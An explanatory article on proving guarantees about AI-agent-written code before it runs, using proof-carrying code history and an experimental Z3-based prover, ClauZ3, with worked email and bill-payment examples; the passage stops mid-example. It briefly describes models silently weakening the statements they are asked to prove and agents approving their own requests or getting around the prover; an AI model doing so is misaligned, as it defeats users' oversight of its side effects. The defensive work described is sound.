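# Formal Proof of Guarantees about Untrusted AI-Written Code: What Can and Cannot Be Certified

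## What does it mean to prove a guarantee about untrusted code?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing or inspection, to establish what a program will do. Programmers have mostly applied it to their own software, such as compilers and operating-system kernels. Since the 1990s, researchers have also applied it to untrusted code, meaning code whose author the user has no reason to trust. AI agents have made running such code an everyday occurrence. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by writing code and running it on the user's machine. This code has side effects, which are anything a program does to the world outside itself, such as sending an email, writing a file, or moving money.

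An agent usually has to get permission before it runs code. *ClauZ3*, the introduction to an experimental open-source prover of the same name, starts with a typical case. A user wants to email a status update about the day's software release to bob@example.com. The agent writes a script of about twenty lines that logs in to a mail server, pastes the last ten entries of the project's change log into the message, and sends it to Bob and to every address in `CC_LIST`, a setting stored on the machine. The user sees the script with the line "Allow this? [y/N]" underneath, for the eighth time that session. They can read the code, perhaps notice `CC_LIST`, and look up what it contains, or they can refuse and lose the work, or they can type y.

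The user's question is much narrower. They want to know whether the script will email anyone other than Bob. In other cases, they might ask whether a script will withdraw more than five dollars, or read anything under `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds secret login keys. Each of these questions fits on one line and can be understood without knowing Python. If a machine could answer the question before the script ran, the user could approve the answer without reading the code. A *guarantee* is a precise version of such an answer. It is a claim about what one program will or will not do, in a form that a prover can check. *Specification* is the broader term for any formal statement of what a program must do.

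### One small program, tested and proved

The basic ideas of program proof fit into five lines of Python.

```python
def notify(build: int) -> None:
    addr = "bob@example.com"
    if 7 * build == 8638:
        addr = "ann@example.com"
    send_email(addr, "Deploy finished")
```

The guarantee that `notify` emails only Bob is false, because it emails Ann for build number 1234. A tester who ran it on build numbers 1 to 1,000 with a fake mail server would miss this and see a thousand messages to Bob. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of trying, but a proof has to cover every integer, so it cannot work by running the program on one number after another.

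Symbolic execution avoids this by running the program with `build` as an unknown. At the `if`, the run splits in two, and each branch carries a path condition, the formula that describes which inputs lead there. The address is Ann's if 7 × build = 8638 and Bob's if 7 × build ≠ 8638. The prover then uses an SMT solver to look for a counterexample, an integer that makes the program reach `send_email` with an address other than Bob's. An SMT solver finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that none exist. Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, would return "sat" here, for satisfiable, with build = 1234, so the guarantee fails.

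If we change 8638 to 8639, no integer leads to the bad line, because 8639 is not a multiple of 7. The solver returns "unsat", and the guarantee holds even though Ann's address is still in the text. A scan for suspicious addresses would wrongly flag this second program.

The proof also needs a description of `send_email` itself, because symbolically executing a whole mail system is impractical. This description usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the function is called, and a postcondition, which holds once it returns. In ClauZ3's example, the precondition is that the address contains an @ sign, and the postcondition is that the function returns nothing. The caller must establish the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition.

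Neither condition determines who receives email. "Emails only Bob" is a claim about everything the program does while it runs, and is what computer scientists call a safety property. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) uses Leslie Lamport's definition of such a property, which is that no "bad thing" occurs during any execution. A safety property can forbid actions but cannot require them, so a program that sends no email at all satisfies "emails only Bob".

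A prover is sound if whatever it accepts is true of every real run covered by its assumptions. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the prover to be sound: its model of Python, the solver, and the description of `send_email`. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) points out that any bug in that base may cause the prover to accept an unsafe program. The base includes neither the program being checked nor its author, so the method suits code from an untrusted author.

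### Code that brings its own proof

The idea of running untrusted code because it comes with a proof is thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to the kernel, the core of an operating system. Application developers sometimes want to run their own code in the kernel for speed, but one stray write to memory there can damage everything else on the machine. In the paper's scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, a specification that all incoming code must meet. The untrusted producer supplies machine code along with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, then runs the code without monitoring it.

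The policy has three parts. The first is a procedure that turns any piece of code into a logical formula, called the safety predicate, which is true only if the code is safe. The second is the set of axioms and rules that a proof may use. The third is a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees will hold whenever it calls the code.

Necula and Lee's small example shows how these fit together. A kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words of memory, a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's code receives the address of its own entry in register r0. It may read both words, and may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Slightly simplified, the precondition is:

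```
r0 is a valid 64-bit value, and
readable(r0), and
readable(r0 + 8), and
if memory[r0] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)
```

The user's program, seven instructions long, adds one to the data word when the tag permits. Its authors made it roundabout on purpose: it computes the address r0 + 8 and later finds the tag by subtracting 8 again. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction and collects one requirement for each access to memory. A load needs a readable address. A store needs a writable one, but only on the branch where the store happens. The safety predicate is then that, for every r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies:

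```
readable(r0 + 8), and
readable(r0 + 8 - 8), and
if memory[r0 + 8 - 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)
```

The proof needs one arithmetic fact, that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. On a 64-bit machine, where sums wrap around, this holds only because r0 started as a valid register value. Given this fact, each line of the predicate matches a line of the precondition. The kernel took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

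The kernel computes the safety predicate itself from the code it received, then checks whether the enclosed proof proves that predicate. This prevents tampering from getting unsafe code accepted. If someone alters the code, the predicate very probably changes and the old proof no longer fits. If someone alters the proof, it is either invalid or proves something else. If an attacker changes both and the proof is still valid for the new predicate, the new code is also safe. A digital signature doesn't guarantee safety, because it only establishes who sent a program, and a trusted sender can sign an unsafe one. Instead of trusting the code's author, the kernel's owner must trust the implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of the policy (Necula, 1997, *Proof-Carrying Code*). The 1996 checker was about five pages of C.

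The main experiment used packet filters, small routines that look at each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, to write only to the scratch area, and to jump only forward, and it put certain registers off limits. Code that only jumps forward has no loops, so every filter also comes to an end. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor. (IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.)

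| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then ran these filters, and equivalents built in other ways, on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. Filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks each memory access at run time, were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Necula reports that the proof-carrying filters were faster by a factor of two than filters written in the safe subset of the language Modula-3. Part of both gaps comes from hand-tuning the assembly code of the proof-carrying filters. The proofs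 made that code acceptable to run but did not speed it up. The cleanest comparison is with software fault isolation, in which a tool inserts run-time checks into machine code, because they added those checks to the same assembly filters. The proof-carrying versions ran about 25% faster.

But the proof has to be checked once, which takes time. Filter 4 made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with inserted checks. At the measured network rate of a thousand packets a second, that takes between one and 28 seconds.

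Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, far longer than checking it, when the theorem prover, which Necula and Lee admit was a toy, needed no help from the programmer. Loops did require help. For a checksum routine of 39 instructions, Necula and Lee had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. They named the automation of proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Instead, according to Jin, Gaidis and Kemerlis, a much extended form of the Berkeley Packet Filter, the slowest competitor in the 1996 test, has become the de facto standard for running users' code inside a kernel. They add that it disproportionately enlarges the part of the kernel open to attack.

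Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher on verified compilers reports that a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. A comparable proof had earlier taken the researcher several months. This is one expert's account of a few projects, and the expert stepped in when the agent got stuck. As in 1996, the user has to trust the specification and the proof checker but does not have to trust the model. But the researcher also warns that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. A proof checker doesn't catch this, because it only checks that the proof is valid for the statement it is given.

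ClauZ3 has the same roles, with the agent as the untrusted producer. However, *Background And Related Work*, from the project's documentation, notes that ClauZ3's prover proves each program from scratch instead of checking a proof the agent supplies.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved that, for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no general method can decide whether any given program has it. No improvement in provers will remove this limit. The theorem applies only to behaviour, and some properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `if`, are easy to decide.

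No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it emails only Bob. If one could, it could also decide whether any computation Q that sends no mail ever finishes. We could build a program that runs Q and then emails Ann, which would email Ann exactly when Q finishes, and run the checker on it. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can decide this for every Q. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato have since proved a version of Rice's theorem specifically for program analysers and verifiers, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*.

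The theorem shows that no checker can be right whenever it accepts, accept every good program, and always finish. A prover that checks side effects therefore does not try to accept every good program, and may reject some harmless ones. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) conclude more generally in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software must involve approximation. A checker that rejects every program is sound and fast but useless, so the engineering task is to make needless rejections rare. Rice noted that special methods for particular functions will exist.

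Suppose the test `7 * build == 8638` in `notify` were replaced with a hard equation in several unknowns. The solver may run out of time without finding a solution or excluding one, and a sound prover then has to refuse the program. The refusal is needless if the equation has no solution, because the program would then only ever have mailed Bob. The program's author can easily fix this by putting `if addr == "bob@example.com":` in front of `send_email`. The path condition at that line then contains the fact that the address is Bob's, so the solver can ignore the equation. Necula and Lee describe the same remedy: a producer who cannot find a proof may insert extra run-time checks until the proof becomes easy. Their scheme also leaves the whole search to the producer, since checking a finished proof always ends with an answer.

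For an agent's code, rejecting some safe programs is better than accepting an unsafe one. The agent can rewrite a rejected program in seconds, but a wrongly accepted program may send an email that nobody can recall.

### Correct, harmless, or as stated

A prover certifies that a program satisfies a stated guarantee, under the assumptions of the trusted computing base. It does not certify that the program is correct, meaning it does what the user wanted, or harmless, meaning it does nothing the user would object to, though people who hear that a program "has been verified" tend to assume one or the other.

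The packet filters show how far a proven guarantee can be from correctness. Their postcondition was "true", which places no condition on the result. A version of Filter 4 that rejected every packet could therefore have carried a valid proof. It would have kept the kernel safe while passing no packets to the application. Safety was the right guarantee for the kernel's owner to ask for, but the application's owner needed a different one.

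A correct program can be dangerous, too. Kamran and colleagues, who adapted proof-carrying code to language models, had GPT-4 write Python that appends a given file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. The code did what the task described, but it also accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder towards a system file. When they moved the task to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added preconditions against such paths, GPT-4 produced a version that passed verification on the first attempt. They treated safety and correctness as separate research questions. The verifier could settle whether the code was safe, for the properties they had chosen, but they had to read the code to find out whether it was correct. The study covers a single task, so it shows that the method can work but little about how often it does.

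Their paper also has an example of incorrect and harmful code that would still pass a reasonable-sounding check. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was given a function to complete that should fetch the user's public key, the half of a login key pair that is safe to share. Its completion returns the private key instead. The guarantee "reads one file and sends nothing" is true of that function. If another program then emails the key to Bob, the guarantee "emails only Bob" is true of that program, and a sound prover that can analyze the code will accept it. To rule out that program, the user also needs a guarantee about what the message may contain.

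## How does a prover check an agent's guarantee before the program runs?

ClauZ3 divides the work between a user, an agent, and the author of the trusted layer. The trusted layer is the small audited set of functions through which all side effects must pass, together with the assumptions the prover makes about them. ClauZ3's *Concepts* gives each role a different degree of trust:

| Role | Writes | Trusted for |
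|---|---|---|
| User | nothing | the final decision to approve or reject |
| Agent | the program and its guarantees | nothing |
| Author of the trusted layer | the functions with side effects, and the predicates available for guarantees | everything, because an error here makes the proof wrong |

ClauZ3 calls the third role the "Trusted Layer Engineer". An AI agent may fill this role too, but the role is security-critical whoever fills it. In ClauZ3 the agent proposes the guarantee for its own program and the user decides whether it is good enough, whereas in Necula and Lee's scheme the kernel published the policy and the producer had to meet it. No language model takes part in the check, which ClauZ3's *FAQ* describes as a deterministic proof using Z3.

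### The code each side writes

In the project's email example, the author of the trusted layer writes the function that sends mail:

```python
@clauz3.requires(lambda addr, msg: "@" in addr)  # precondition
@clauz3.trusted  # effect marker
def send_email(addr: str, msg: str) -> None:
    ...
```

The lines that begin with @ are decorators, which attach information to the function below them. `requires` specifies that the address must contain an @ sign, and `trusted` marks `send_email` as a point where the program interacts with the outside world. Older ClauZ3 code uses `@deal.pre` and `@deal.has("trusted")` instead, named after Deal, a Python library that checks such conditions while a program runs.

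The same author writes the contract vocabulary, the ready-made predicates from which agents build guarantees. The line `Email = effect(send_email)` gives the name `Email` to all the calls to `send_email` that the program can make. The predicate for "emails only these people" builds on it:

```python
@contract
def only(addresses: list[str]) -> ContractSpec:
    return Email.all(lambda call: call.addr in addresses)
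```

`Email.all(...)` is true if each of those calls has an address in the list. Nothing about email is built into the prover. It takes the field name `addr` from the definition of `send_email`, and it would treat a function that moves money or writes files the same way.

The agent then writes the program, with its guarantee on top:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(emails.only(["bob@example.com"]))
def main() -> None:
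    message = "Deploy finished"
    send_email("bob@example.com", message)
```

The guarantee line has no effect when the program runs, because only the prover reads it. According to the release page of *ClauZ3*, a guarantee must call a predicate from the contract vocabulary, and its arguments must be literal values, such as an address written out in full. Otherwise, an agent could define its own version of `only` that is true of every program, or write `emails.only(CC_LIST)`, which would require the user to look up what `CC_LIST` contains.

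### From a call to an effect fact

The prover executes `main` symbolically. When it comes to a call to a trusted function, it skips the function's body and turns the precondition into a proof obligation, something it must prove before it can accept the program. Here the obligation is that the address contains an @ sign whenever the program reaches this line. It also records the call as an effect fact, which for the program above looks like this:

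```
name:            send_email
arguments:       addr = "bob@example.com", msg = "Deploy finished"
path condition:  true
```

The path condition is "true" because `main` makes this call on every run. ClauZ3's *Generic Effect Specs* compares the facts to rows in a table. The function's name identifies the table, its parameters are the columns, and a predicate such as `only` is a query over the rows. Once the table is complete, the prover evaluates the guarantee on it and no longer needs the Python code.

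An `if` makes the facts more interesting. ClauZ3 executes both branches and merges the results under the branch condition. In the earlier `notify` program, the variable `addr` has a single value after the `if`, but that value is a formula:

```
addr = "ann@example.com"  if 7 * build = 8638
       "bob@example.com"  otherwise
```

The one call to `send_email` then produces one effect fact, with this formula as its address and "true" as its path condition. If `notify` instead had a separate call in each branch, the prover would record two facts:

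| Address | Path condition |
|---|---|
| ann@example.com | 7 × build = 8638 |
| bob@example.com | 7 × build ≠ 8638 |

Both versions describe the same behaviour, but merging takes fewer runs. A program with ten `if` statements in a row can have 1,024 routes through it, and a prover that followed each route separately would need that many runs. With merging, it needs only one, though the solver receives a more complicated formula.

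The prover treats any side effect without a fact as one that does not happen. ClauZ3's *Effect IR*, a design note on this stage of the prover, states that this assumes symbolic execution has found every effect the program can reach. If the prover skipped a loop it could not analyse, and that loop contained a call that emails Ann, the table would have no row for the call and the guarantee "emails only Bob" would look true. The prover therefore has to reject programs that contain constructs it doesn't support, even when those programs are harmless.

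### The search for a violation

The prover now has a list of calls to `send_email`. Write aᵢ for the address in call number i, cᵢ for its path condition, and L for the list of allowed addresses. The guarantee `only(L)` and its opposite are:

```
guarantee:  for every call i,  if cᵢ then aᵢ is in L
violation:  for some call i,   cᵢ and aᵢ is not in L
```

The prover gives Z3 a formula that describes a violation of the guarantee, and Z3 searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the guarantee is proved, because no run of the program can break it.

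For the program that emails Bob, the violation is:

```
true and "bob@example.com" is not in ["bob@example.com"]
```

Nothing can make this true, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the prover accepts the program. Suppose the agent keeps the guarantee but writes Ann's address in the call. The violation becomes:

```
true and "ann@example.com" is not in ["bob@example.com"]
```

This is true, so Z3 returns "sat". In the *ClauZ3* walkthrough, the output then reads "failed guarantee", with the counterexample `addr = "ann@example.com"`. The user is never asked to approve this program, and no email goes out.

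Neither program has any unknowns, so a reader could check both at a glance. With `notify`, Z3 also has to find the build number that leads to Ann.

Z3 checks preconditions the same way, by looking for a run that reaches the call with the precondition false. In ClauZ3's *Email example*, the prover rejects a program that calls `send_email("not-an-email", "hi")` because the address has no @ sign. The program's stated guarantee is that it emails only Bob, so it would fail that guarantee even without the precondition. Deal enforces the same precondition at run time, so if someone runs the call without a proof, Python stops there with the error `addr must contain "@"`.

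A rejection does not always mean that the guarantee is false. The prover reports a failure when it has a counterexample and a skip when the program uses something outside the supported part of Python. One of the project's test programs has a true guarantee and a `while` loop that runs a limited number of times, but the prover skips it and ClauZ3 refuses to run it. The agent can respond to a counterexample by fixing the program or the claim, and to a skip by rewriting the same program in supported Python.

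### Paying a bill of unknown size

In the project's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a card bill but spend no more than $500. The agent writes a program that looks up the balance and pays the balance or $500, whichever is smaller. Because the program runs only after the proof, the prover has to show, without knowing the balance, that the program will spend no more than $500.

The trusted layer in ClauZ3's *Bank example* has two functions. `balance(account)` returns the amount outstanding, and its postcondition is that this amount is at least zero. `withdraw(account, amount)` makes a payment, and its precondition is that the amount is at least zero. There are also two predicates. `max_spend(limit)` is true if all withdrawals together come to no more than the limit, and `only_account(account)` is true if every withdrawal names that account. The following program is a reconstruction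 from the project's description of the run, without its import lines:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.max_spend(500))
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.only_account("card"))
def main() -> None:
    owed = balance("card")
    withdraw("card", min(owed, 500))
```

Let b be the balance. The prover does not contact the bank. It treats b as an unknown whole number and, from the postcondition of `balance`, assumes b ≥ 0. The call to `withdraw` produces one effect fact with the account "card", the path condition "true", and this amount:

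```
amount = b    if b ≤ 500
         500  if b > 500
```

To violate the cap, the total would have to exceed 500. There is only one withdrawal, so the total is the amount above, and a violation would have to satisfy one of these lines:

```
balance within the cap:  b ≥ 0  and  b ≤ 500  and  b > 500
balance above the cap:   b ≥ 0  and  b > 500  and  500 > 500
```

The first line requires a number that is both at most 500 and more than 500, and the second requires 500 to be more than itself. No balance satisfies either line, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the spending guarantee holds for every possible bill. The account guarantee is simpler to check because the only withdrawal is from "card".

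The prover must also show that the program never withdraws a negative amount. A violation of this precondition would have to satisfy one of the following:

```
balance within the cap:  b ≥ 0  and  b ≤ 500  and  b < 0
balance above the cap:   b ≥ 0  and  b > 500  and  500 < 0
```

Both lines are also impossible, but the first is impossible only because of the assumption b ≥ 0. Without that assumption, a balance of −20 would be a counterexample and the prover would reject the program. The proof of the cap does not use this assumption.

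`max_spend` needs the precondition because the predicate only adds up amounts. Without the precondition, a program could withdraw 700 and then −300 for a total of 400, which is under the cap. Because `withdraw` forbids negative amounts, the prover rejects that program. Whoever writes the trusted layer has to anticipate gaps like this, and also decides what unit the 500 is in. If `withdraw` counted in cents, the same proof would still hold, but the cap would be five dollars.

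The agent could also have written the choice as an explicit `if`:

```python
    if owed <= 500:
        withdraw("card", owed)
    else:
        withdraw("card", 500)
```

The prover then records two effect facts, one for b with the path condition b ≤ 500, and one for 500 with the path condition b > 500. When it computes the total, a withdrawal counts as zero if its path condition is false:

```
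total = (b if b ≤ 500, otherwise 0) + (500 if b > 500, otherwise 0)
```

Exactly one of the two conditions holds for any balance, so the total is either b or 500, and the proof is the same as before. If the prover ignored path conditions, it would add both withdrawals and get b + 500. It would then reject this harmless program, because every positive balance would seem to break the cap.

The project's tests for the bank example include two faulty versions of the bill payment that the prover should reject. In the first, the program has no cap and pays the whole balance, so a balance of $501 breaks the guarantee that it pays at most $500. In the second, the program pays up to $500 but the guarantee promises at most $400, so a balance of $401 breaks it.

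ClauZ3's documentation is inconsistent about whether the prover can use a returned balance this way. Its description of the supported Python subset lists meaningful return values from trusted functions as a known gap, but the bank example gives `balance` a postcondition, and the example's tests pass only if the prover accepts the capped payment.

### Approval, receipt, execution

The agent submits the program and its guarantees together, through the `clauz3 run` command. This command must be the agent's only way to cause side effects. In the project's walkthrough, the agent's harness (the software that carries out the model's commands) allows `clauz3` commands and blocks every other command that could have a side effect.

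ClauZ3's *Approval Service* sets out the order of events. `clauz3 run` proves the program first and stops if any proof fails. If every proof succeeds, it sends a request to the approval service, a separate program that puts the decision to the user. The request contains the guarantees, the results of the proofs, the program itself and a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the program does. For the card bill, the user would see these two guarantees, with the code available but folded away:

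```
bank.max_spend(500)
bank.only_account('card')
```

By default, `clauz3 run` waits up to 300 seconds for an answer. If the user rejects the request, the program doesn't run, and the agent can read any reason the user gave. The user can also reply that the guarantee is too vague, in which case the agent should revise it and submit a new request.

If the user approves, the approval service returns a digitally signed receipt. `clauz3 run` verifies the signature before it executes anything, and refuses to execute without a key to verify it. The user or the harness has to start the approval service and keep it out of the agent's reach, since an agent that controlled it could approve its own requests. The trusted functions do not yet check for a receipt, so it protects only execution through `clauz3 run`.

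`main` now runs for the first time and looks up the real balance. If the bill is $310, the program pays $310, and if it is $620, the program pays $500. Because the proof covers every balance, the user did not have to know the balance when approving, and it does not matter if it has changed since. The agent then tells the user in ordinary language that the payment went through.

### Why the decision comes before the first side effect

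An alternative to proving the program is to watch it. A runtime monitor allows or blocks each action as the program attempts it. One of ClauZ3's examples of a bad program shows where this can go wrong:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.max_spend(5))
def main() -> None:
    withdraw("checking", 2)
    withdraw("checking", 4)
```

A monitor with a limit of 5 would allow the first withdrawal of 2, then block the second because it would bring the total to 6. The limit holds, but the account is already down by 2. If the withdrawals were two parts of one purchase, the user has paid for part of it and received nothing, and someone has to reverse the first payment.

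Allowing the first withdrawal was correct given the information the monitor had, because the second had not happened yet. The prover examines the whole program before it runs, so it can add 2 and 4 and reject the program. The agent can then write a new one before any money has moved.

The drawback is that the prover must consider branches the program may never take. Suppose a daily program emails Bob if a release succeeds and Ann if it fails. Under the guarantee "emails only Bob", the prover rejects the program every day, even when the release succeeds. A monitor would let the program run and block only the emails to Ann. The user may reasonably prefer the monitor when the task's actions are independent and easy to undo.

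The project describes execution as all or nothing, but this applies only to permission. The proof prevents transactions from being left half-finished because a forbidden action was discovered partway through. An approved program can still stop after the first of two payments if the network fails or an assumption in the trusted layer is false. For example, if the bank returned a balance of −20, the run-time check on `balance` would halt the program at that call, and any earlier payment would stand.

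### A research experiment, as of October 2026

ClauZ3 is "a research experiment, not a finished product", according to its FAQ, and its release page also lists it as experimental. Its newest release at the time of writing is version 0.2.1. The Python Package Index, the public repository for Python software, verified the origin of that release on 19 October 2026.

The underlying method is older than ClauZ3. Deal's *Formal verification* dates the Deal library to 2018 and deal-solver to 2021. Deal-solver translates Python code and its stated conditions into theorems for Z3. ClauZ3 contains a modified copy of deal-solver and adds effect facts, the predicates over them, and the approval step.

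*ClauZ3* has changed quickly, and some of its documentation is out of date. Version 0.1.4 came with five worked examples and required a receipt before execution. Version 0.2.1 has ten examples and also checks the receipt's signature, but the FAQ still describes approval and receipts as design notes only. The `send_email`, `balance` and `withdraw` functions in the examples are mock-ups that send no mail and move no money. ClauZ3 also comes with working tools, including ones for files and Gmail.

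The public evidence that the prover works consists mainly of these examples and their tests. For seven of the ten, the tests specify exactly what the prover should conclude about each program. The other three, on home automation, laboratory equipment and share trading, lack a complete list of expected conclusions. Their tests of bad programs check only that the prover rejects them, so a rejection for the wrong reason would still pass. The larger gap, which *Background And Related Work* acknowledges, is that the project has no benchmark of plausible agent-written programs designed to violate their guarantees. Without one, there is no measure of how often the prover would wrongly accept a program from an agent trying to get around it, or reject a harmless one.

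## How much of Python can a prover handle?

ClauZ3 rejects every program it cannot analyse, so it is useful only if agents can do real work in the part of Python it supports. Deal, the library whose solver ClauZ3 builds on, warns users that its verifier will work for only about 1% of their code. That figure is a rough warning rather than a measurement, and it refers to code that people wrote without a prover in mind. An agent can write for the prover from the start, so the figure matters less than which parts of Python the agent has to give up.

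### What makes Python hard to prove things about

To turn a line of code into a formula, a prover must know what the line does. In Python, the text often does not settle this. One reason is that Python only learns the types of values when the program runs:

```python
def combine(a, b):
    return a + b
```

If `combine(a, b)` returns `a + b`, then `combine(2, 3)` returns 5 and `combine("2", "3")` returns "23". The solver has different rules for numbers and text, so the prover cannot translate `+` without the types of `a` and `b`. A programmer can also define a class for which `+` does something else, such as sending an email.

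A program can also replace a function while it runs:

```python
import mailer

mailer.email_bob = mailer.email_everyone
mailer.email_bob("Deploy finished")
```

A prover that looked up the original definition of `email_bob` would prove something about a function that this program never calls.

With `eval`, which runs a piece of text as Python code, the important code may not be in the program at all:

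```python
text = open("notes.txt").read()
eval(text)
```

This program executes whatever instructions `notes.txt` contains at that moment. Dynamic imports cause the same problem, because a program can load a module whose name it reads from a setting.

Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program's normal course, add branches that do not appear in the source code. Young and Bjørner's *How to train your program verifier* gives an example from DeepSpeed, a library for training AI models. One of its functions uses the line `assert numerator % denominator == 0` to report when one number does not divide another. If the denominator is zero, Python raises a division error before the `assert` can produce its helpful message. A prover has to consider a similar branch at every division, list index and dictionary lookup.

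Deal's solver also cannot interpret C code, which makes up much of Python's standard library, so somebody would have to rewrite each of those C functions by hand as a Z3 formula.

Deal's documentation also warns about values that change in place, because Z3 has no concept of them. The following program shows the danger:

```python
to = ["bob@example.com"]
cc = to
cc[0] = "ann@example.com"
send_email(to[0], "Deploy finished")
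```

It emails Ann, because `to` and `cc` are two names for the same list. A prover that treated them as separate lists would conclude that the email goes to Bob and accept a false guarantee. According to its documentation, Deal's solver misses some bugs of this kind. ClauZ3 accepts assignments to list items, but its language page has no rule about shared lists, so these four lines would make a good test of it.

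### The subset ClauZ3 accepts

ClauZ3 avoids most of these obstacles by leaving out the features that cause them. Function arguments need type annotations. A program can assign to local names and to items in a container, but it cannot assign to a module's attributes the way the `mailer` example does. It may not call `eval`. It can raise an exception but not catch one, so any exception ends the run. Library code sits inside trusted functions, whose bodies the prover skips.

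The following table condenses ClauZ3's language page as it stood in June 2026, with the entries on loops and `+=` corrected from the project's other documentation:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Argument types | `bool`, `int`, `float`, `str`, text patterns, and lists, sets, dictionaries and tuples | missing annotations, other types |
| Statements | assignment, `+=` on strings, `if`, `assert`, `return`, `raise`, nested functions, some `for` loops | `while`, `with`, `try`, `async`, `match`, `del`, annotated assignments such as `x: int = 1` |
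| Expressions | arithmetic, comparisons, indexing, slices without a step, simple list comprehensions | set and dictionary comprehensions |
| Calls | functions in the same file, trusted functions, 14 built-in functions such as `min` and `len`, some string methods | other library functions, `**kwargs` |

Anything the prover skips is a reason to refuse the program. In June, the command-line tool could leave that refusal to the runner. In version 0.2.1, ClauZ3's tests check that the runner refuses before asking the user for approval.

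The prover also interprets some accepted code differently than Python does. In Python, `ready and send_email(addr, msg)` sends nothing if `ready` is false, because Python stops at the first false value. The language page tells agents not to rely on this to avoid a side effect. The prover may treat the email as sent and reject a harmless program. An `if` statement avoids the problem.

### Which loops work, and since when

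The June language page lists `for` and `while` as unsupported, but it was already out of date on `for`. PyPI (2026), the Python Package Index, dates version 0.1.4 to 27 May 2026, and that version supports two kinds of `for` loop, according to its release page, ClauZ3's *Static contracts for agent-authored Python*. Both are still in version 0.2.1, from October, but `while` remains unsupported. The June page also lists `+=` as unsupported, but version 0.2.1 handles it for strings by rewriting `msg += x` as `msg = msg + x`.

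ClauZ3's *Symbolic Iteration* explains how the two kinds of loop work. If the number of passes is written in the program, the prover unrolls the loop, meaning it copies out the body once for each pass:

```python
for _ in range(5):
    withdraw("checking", 10)
```

This produces five ordinary effect facts and a total of 50. A loop over a list written out in full works the same way, but a loop over `range(n)` does not when `n` is unknown.

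The other kind goes through the rows that a trusted database query returns:

```python
for row in db_query("users", where={"consented": True}):
    send_email(row.email, "Newsletter")
```

The number of users is unknown before the run, so the prover cannot write out each pass of the loop. It executes the loop body once for row i, with i unknown. The resulting effect fact is that, for every i, the program emails the address in row i. Whoever writes the trusted layer has to declare the columns in advance, so that the prover can rely on each row having an `email` field containing text.

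The body of such a loop may not contain `break`, `continue` or `return`, and it may not carry a running total from one pass to the next. These restrictions make the shortcut sound, because if no pass depends on an earlier one, whatever holds for an arbitrary row holds for every row.

### Why an unbounded loop needs an invariant

A `while` loop usually does carry something from pass to pass. The following program pays bills until none are left, but should never spend more than $500:

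```python
spent = 0
while has_next_bill():
    amount = min(next_bill(), 500 - spent)
    withdraw("card", amount)
    spent = spent + amount
```

Unrolling this loop ten times would only prove the limit for up to ten bills. *Loops in Static Symbolic Execution* describes the standard solution, a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true after any number of passes. The prover has to show that the invariant holds before the first pass, and that if it holds at the start of any pass, it also holds at the end. The invariant then holds for any number of bills.

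The obvious candidate is "the total withdrawn is at most 500". This is true of every run, but the prover cannot show that a pass preserves it. Suppose a pass starts with 500 already withdrawn and `spent` equal to 0. The candidate holds at that point, but the pass can withdraw another 500. No real run gets into this state, because `spent` keeps track of the withdrawals, but the candidate does not contain that fact. A stronger invariant does:

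```
total withdrawn = spent,  and  spent ≤ 500
```

Before the first pass, the total withdrawn and `spent` are both 0. During each pass, the program withdraws at most 500 − `spent` and adds the same amount to `spent`, so the two stay equal and neither exceeds 500.

Finding the stronger statement takes some insight, and no method can find one for every loop that needs it. An agent could supply the invariant along with the program, and nobody would have to trust it, because a wrong invariant only makes the proof fail. But Deal has no way to state an invariant, and ClauZ3's language page doesn't describe a way to do so. Another prover built on Z3 limits loops to 256 passes and rejects loops without a bound, according to its documentation, *Supported Python Subset*. The prover also rejects strings and lists, so it could not express a list of allowed email addresses.

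### An ordinary script, line by line

The mail script from the start of ClauZ3's introduction shows what these restrictions mean for an agent. This is a shortened version, with numbers marking the lines that fall outside the subset:

```python
import os, smtplib

def send(addr: str, body: str) -> None:
    with smtplib.SMTP_SSL(os.environ["SMTP_HOST"]) as server:  # 1
        server.login(os.environ["SMTP_USER"],                  # 2
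                     os.environ["SMTP_PASS"])
        server.sendmail("ops@example.com", addr, body)         # 3

log = os.popen("git log --oneline -n 10").read()               # 4
body = f"Deploy notes:\n\n{log}"                               # 5
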